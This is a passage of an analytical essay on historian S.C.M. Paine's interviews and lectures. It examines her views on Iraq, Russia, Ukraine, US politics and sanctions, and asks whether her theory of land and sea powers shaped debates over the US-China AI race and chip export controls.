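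When Smith tested her on Iraq, Paine distinguished between two wars. She said George H. W. Bush strengthened the international order in 1991 by building a coalition to reverse Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but his son damaged it in 2003 by starting a war of choice over the objections of close allies. She thought Iraq's authoritarian neighbours were always going to obstruct a democracy there, and that the money would have done more good at home.

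Paine rejected Smith's suggestion that the 2003 invasion of Iraq had encouraged Russia and China. She said Americans "flatter themselves" by assuming that other countries act in response to the United States. In her view, Vladimir Putin cared much more about how little punishment he had faced for attacking Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. This is a reasonable answer about Putin's motives, but it leaves out the governments that had to decide whether to punish him. Some of them may have found American appeals to international law harder to take seriously after the invasion.

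Paine's answers also treat Russia and the United States differently. She attributes Russia's invasions of its neighbours to its character as a continental power, but the American invasion of Iraq to a president's mistake. She may be right, but she would need a way to tell character from error that doesn't depend on which country invaded. She is more even-handed in her 2025 essay, where she criticises Washington for behaving like a continental power itself.

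### Russia's motives

One Hacker News commenter admired Paine's reading and clear-headedness but complained of an "apparent lack of empathy" towards the people in her history. The commenter thought she understood how China's century of humiliation by foreign powers shapes its policy, but missed how historical memory plays a similar role between Russia and Ukraine. Many Ukrainians remember the Soviet famine and see Russia as the aggressor, while many Russians remember the Second World War and see Ukrainians as people who sided with the Nazis.

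This anonymous comment oversimplifies the history. Far more Ukrainians fought in the Red Army than on the German side, and the commenter admitted that the truth was "more nuanced". But the commenter has found a gap in Paine's account. She told Smith that Russia's leaders want to rebuild the Soviet empire and can't tolerate a successful democracy next door, because Russians would ask why they don't live as well. She dismissed talk of Ukrainian Nazis as a "dystopian fairytale". She is right about that, but she should also explain why so many Russians believe it. Memories of the Second World War are an obvious possible reason.

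The two explanations are compatible, since Paine is talking about what Putin wants and the commenter about what ordinary Russians feel. Paine thinks the Russian army may break because its soldiers have no compelling reason to fight for Ukrainian land. If many of them believe they are fighting their grandparents' war again, they may hold out longer than she expects. She also insists that Putin's aims are independent of American actions, which is hard to reconcile with the view, common among realist scholars of international relations, that NATO's expansion helped provoke him. She would have to argue against that view in detail to persuade anyone who holds it.

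### Her comments on American politics

Paine was still teaching at a military college when Smith interviewed her, and the introduction included a disclaimer that the ideas were hers alone. She said the Republican Party was "committing suicide" and that members of Congress who refused to certify the 2020 election had broken their oath of office. If the party could not recover, she said, people who cared about national security and democracy should form another one. She also made a very confident counterfactual claim, that Russian armies would be on Poland's borders if Donald Trump had overturned the 2020 result.

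Smith asked what people in the technology industry could do to help. Paine first advised them not to vote for or donate to Trump or anyone who had declined to certify the election. She then suggested that companies invest in Central America to shorten their supply chains and give people there a reason to stay. Some of her other views would have suited Republicans better. She wanted a deal to stop illegal immigration and thought Americans spent far too much energy arguing about pronouns and bathrooms.

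Smith challenged none of this in the interview. Two readers left admiring comments. One called the interview "brilliant", and the other, who had ancestors in "the party of Lincoln", shared Paine's dismay but hoped the party would change rather than disappear. Both already agreed with her, so their comments don't show how Republicans received the interview. A conservative could accept everything she says about Napoleon and navies but reject her view of Trump, because she bases it on the 2020 election and his admiration for Putin, not on geography.

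The standard Paine applied to Iraq would also count against the Iran war of 2026. She faulted George W. Bush for acting without close allies, and Devereaux notes that the United States went to war with Iran without consulting any of its European allies. Several of them have better minesweepers than the US Navy, because NATO had expected its members to divide up the work.

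## What her ideas contributed to debates about AI and great-power rivalry

Paine seems to have said very little about AI in public. At least twice, an interviewer gave her an obvious opening to discuss it, and she talked about something else. She has spoken for many hours, on Patel's show and elsewhere, so she may well have mentioned it in passing.

### Her remarks on chips and technology

In September 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast discussion after Paine's lecture on the Battle of the Atlantic, Patel suggested that the most likely war between the United States and China would be over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those that train AI models. Paine replied that China might be able to take the island but could be left with "glowing embers". She imagined that the "lovely chip foundry that everyone cares about" would be the first casualty, and saw no way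 for China to capture it intact. She was describing the damage done by conquest, as she does with eastern Ukraine, and didn't mention AI. If she is right, American AI companies would lose their main supplier in the first days of the war.

Patel came closer to AI a month later, in the discussion after Paine's lecture *How Russia sabotaged China's rise*. Her maps of Qing China had reminded him how much a country can lose by falling behind in technology at a "crux-y" time, and he told her that many people in San Francisco thought they were living through one. Paine spoke about technology in general, replying that the United States should perhaps keep investing in it "instead of canceling all the science research projects". She added that the country was throwing away two of its great strengths, its alliances and its lead in innovation.

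Smith gave her another opening when he asked what people in the technology industry could do, and she talked about elections and investment in Central America. When he asked in the Noahpinion interview whether China could outproduce the United States in a long war, she said this was outside her expertise and told him to find someone who knew about production timelines and bottlenecks. Much of the argument about AI and China is over similar production questions, such as how many chips each country can make and how quickly it can build data centres.

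AI did reach Paine's listeners through advertising, though the message came from a sponsor rather than from her. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, sponsored her lecture *The war for India*, released on 16 January 2025. In the advertisement, Scale said it worked with the government to "fuel America's AI advantage" and promoted Defense Llama, a model that helps military staff plan operations. Five days later, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

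### Who has used her ideas

Most of the people who mention Paine by name recommend her, as Tanner Greer did to Patel and several commenters did on Hacker News. They praise her as a historian or a speaker but don't draw a conclusion about AI policy from her work.

The blogger who wrote about her "life-changing" framework borrowed a way of building arguments, and Smith used her contrast between land and sea powers to discuss the new cold war. Of those who borrowed from her, Patel came closest to discussing AI, in his comment about "crux-y" times, but he used her maps as an illustration and could have made the same point from any history of the Industrial Revolution.

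Arguments about AI that depend on Paine's theory are much harder to find, whether from AI labs, think tanks or governments. Transformer's long account of the race narrative names dozens of executives, officials, investors and researchers, but not Paine. This is only weak evidence that she had no influence, because think tanks publish too many papers on AI and China for anyone to read them all, and officials rarely cite the podcasts they listen to. But if her theory were central to the debate, it would be easier to find people using it.

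### What Patel thought AI researchers were missing

In his 2024 progress update for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel had described a gap that a historian like Paine might fill. He wrote that a race with China was "so load-bearing" in the worldview of AI researchers, meaning that many of their other beliefs depended on it. He doubted that they knew what was happening in China, and admitted that he didn't either. People, he wrote, talked about the country as an "ant-colony-like totalitarian blob" that could put trillions of dollars into superintelligence whenever it liked. He suggested making the same claim about America. Anyone who said that America would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster would have to explain who would build it and with whose money.

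Patel praised Paine in the same update but didn't offer her as the remedy. He planned to go to China and find out for himself, which was sensible because her lectures cover only part of what he wanted to know. She explains what she thinks Chinese leaders want and fear. For example, she says the Communist Party will protect its monopoly on power even when this slows growth, which bears on how far Xi Jinping would trust a private AI company with enormous resources. She doesn't describe the ministries, local governments and company budgets that would pay for a giant cluster. Because she talks so much about what Xi wants, a careless listener might believe more strongly in the picture of a single-minded China that Patel was complaining about.

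The specialists whom Transformer interviewed came closer to what he was asking for. They pointed out that AI+, China's main plan for the technology, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's term for AI that can match people at most mental work. The government has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, although a state project to build AGI would probably require that. Its economic planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. But plans don't always reveal what a government is doing, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI.

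### Which came first

The idea of an AI race predates Paine's first interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which came out on 4 October 2023. Transformer, which argues that the race is overstated, dates American fears of losing it to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

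Paine's podcast interviews with Patel can't have led to the Biden administration's broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which were imposed in October 2022, a year before the first interview. Wired traced much of the work behind the controls to a few people who had overlapped at a Georgetown University think tank and in the White House science office.

Paine could have influenced later writing on AI rivalry, but there is no sign that Dario Amodei or Leopold Aschenbrenner drew on her. In 2024 Amodei, of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would build AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and share the benefits with authoritarian states that became democracies. This closely resembles Paine's advice to shut aggressors out of the maritime economy and welcome those that reform, but Amodei credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a research institute.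 Aschenbrenner's essay on the AI race appeared the same year. Both men have been guests on Patel's show and may well have heard of Paine.

The Trump administration then turned towards selling American AI abroad. David Sacks, as the president's AI adviser, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed. Treating foreign countries as markets also resembles Paine's maritime outlook, but Nvidia had its own commercial reasons to support exports. Paine may still have strengthened the convictions of listeners who already believed in a contest with China, though nobody has measured whether she did.

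### Sanctions and chip controls

Paine's argument about sanctions seems the easiest part of her work to apply to export controls. Podcast Digest's summary of her geography lecture quotes her as saying that "Sanctions are like economic chemotherapy". They don't cure the tumour, but they slow its growth at an acceptable cost. The summary may not give her exact words, but she made the same argument to Patel after the Atlantic lecture.

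Paine told Patel that sanctions don't have to be "leak proof". She gave the example of some countries refusing to sell China certain kinds of war materiel if it attacked Taiwan. If that took one or two percentage points off Chinese growth every year, she said, the result over generations would be the difference between North and South Korea. She guessed that an economy losing two points might take 75 years to double instead of 25, which is about right if it would otherwise grow at 2.8 per cent a year.

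The comparison with Korea is considerably exaggerated. A country that loses two points of growth every year for 70 years would otherwise have ended up about four times as rich. South Koreans are, by most estimates, more than twenty times as rich as North Koreans, so most of that gap must have other causes, above all the North's own economic system.

Paine hasn't applied this argument to AI, so the following calculation is not hers. In it, two economies start at 100. One grows by 3 per cent a year, and sanctions hold the other to 1.5 per cent.

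| Years | Growth of 3% | Growth of 1.5% | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 109 | 105 | 4% |
| 10 | 134 | 116 | 14% |
| 25 | 209 | 145 | 31% |
| 50 | 438 | 211 | 52% |

The sanctioned economy is about half the size of the other after 50 years but only 4 per cent smaller after three, and a government that cared enough about AI could easily make up that 4 per cent by spending less on something else. Patel raised a similar objection to Paine. He accepted that a coalition might reduce China's growth over many generations, but asked who would produce more in the near term, as the United States had in the Second World War.

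Timing matters even more for AI. Transformer reports that, after ChatGPT's release, many in Washington came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. If they were right, the kind of sanctions Paine describes would work far too slowly.

Chip controls can work without slowing the whole economy, because they take away one input that AI companies need. If a lab needs 100,000 chips for six months to train a leading model, and export controls leave it with 50,000, the training run would take about a year. The lab would lose six months even if the economy grew as fast as ever. Kilcrease (2026), writing on sanctions for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers technology denial in its own chapter, apart from embargoes and modern sanctions.

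Leaks also matter more when sanctions target a single input. Sanctions on ordinary goods still have most of their effect if a tenth of the banned trade gets through. But if a tenth of the banned chips get through and all go to one lab, that lab might have enough to train the one model that matters. It would still have too few chips to run that model for millions of users.

The damage from chip controls may also fade, whereas Paine argues that the damage from sanctions grows every year. A country short of chips can learn to make them or to manage with fewer. Sacks argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own.

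Paine's account of oil in the Second World War offers a closer parallel. She says the British hold on Malta helped the Allies sink 60 per cent of the tankers carrying oil to the Axis campaign in North Africa. In her view, Erwin Rommel was the better general but lost there because he ran out of supplies. This happened within a couple of years, not over generations. But she also thinks Germany's shortage of oil gave Hitler a reason to invade the Soviet Union, which had plenty.

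By the same reasoning, cutting China off from advanced chips might give it another reason to invade Taiwan. Paine's remark about the foundry suggests that this would be futile, since China couldn't capture it in working order. That would deter Xi only if he believed it, and export controls also reduce what he would lose if the foundry were destroyed, because China could no longer buy the foundry's best chips.

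Paine's argument about compounding would fit AI better if the technology spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change how factories worked, and if China's planners are right to compare AI to it, a shortage of chips could hold back productivity a little every year. Her general case for patience would then be somewhat persuasive, but it would be much weaker if one model could decide the contest by 2030.

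### Restriction or cooperation

A supporter of chip controls could find plenty to quote in Paine. She told Smith that Xi and Putin have "unlimited objectives", meaning they want to overthrow the international order. She also said that compromise with such adversaries is appeasement. In *Why Russia Lost the Cold War*, she says the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to keep up with American weapons, spending at least 40 or 50 per cent of its national product on defence while the United States spent less than 8 per cent.

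Chip controls need allies, however, because the Netherlands and Japan make much of the equipment that chip factories use. Patel doubted that the United States could assemble a coalition against China when most countries trade more with China than with the United States. Paine thought China's neighbours would be frightened enough to join after an attack on Taiwan, but she admitted that "no one's centering around us right now", because Washington was treating its allies badly. In her essay, she warns that the United States will probably fail if it starts "erecting barriers" and undermining global institutions. She is referring to tariffs on friendly countries, and she supports sanctions on aggressors, so it isn't clear whether she would support chip controls imposed before any war.

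People who want the two countries to cooperate on AI could also quote her. She told Patel that it wouldn't go well if the United States tried to corner China, and her Cold War lecture describes an agreement with a rival that turned out far better than Washington expected. The Soviet Union wanted the Helsinki Accords of 1975 to confirm its post-war borders, and Western Europe insisted on adding promises about human rights. Dissidents across the Eastern Bloc then held their governments to those promises. Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, later said that the conference, which the United States had resisted for years, laid the foundations for the end of the Soviet empire. The accords are an awkward precedent for an AI treaty because Chinese leaders know that the Soviet empire ended after signing them.

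Her view of alliances offers a better case for cooperation. She told Smith that countries cooperate much more because they share a deadly enemy than because they share values. In 1942, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had little in common besides their enemy, and their alliance lasted only until Hitler was dead. If Washington and Beijing both came to fear losing control of advanced AI, they might cooperate for the same reason. Whether they should fear it depends on the technology, which Paine's history doesn't cover.

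Paine's work also doesn't settle what China would do if the United States slowed AI development. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would race ahead "complete BS". Paine's description of Xi as a ruler who wants to dominate his neighbours suggests that he would take advantage of a pause. But she also describes a Communist Party that gives up growth to stay in control, and such a party might welcome a reason to slow a technology it couldn't fully control.
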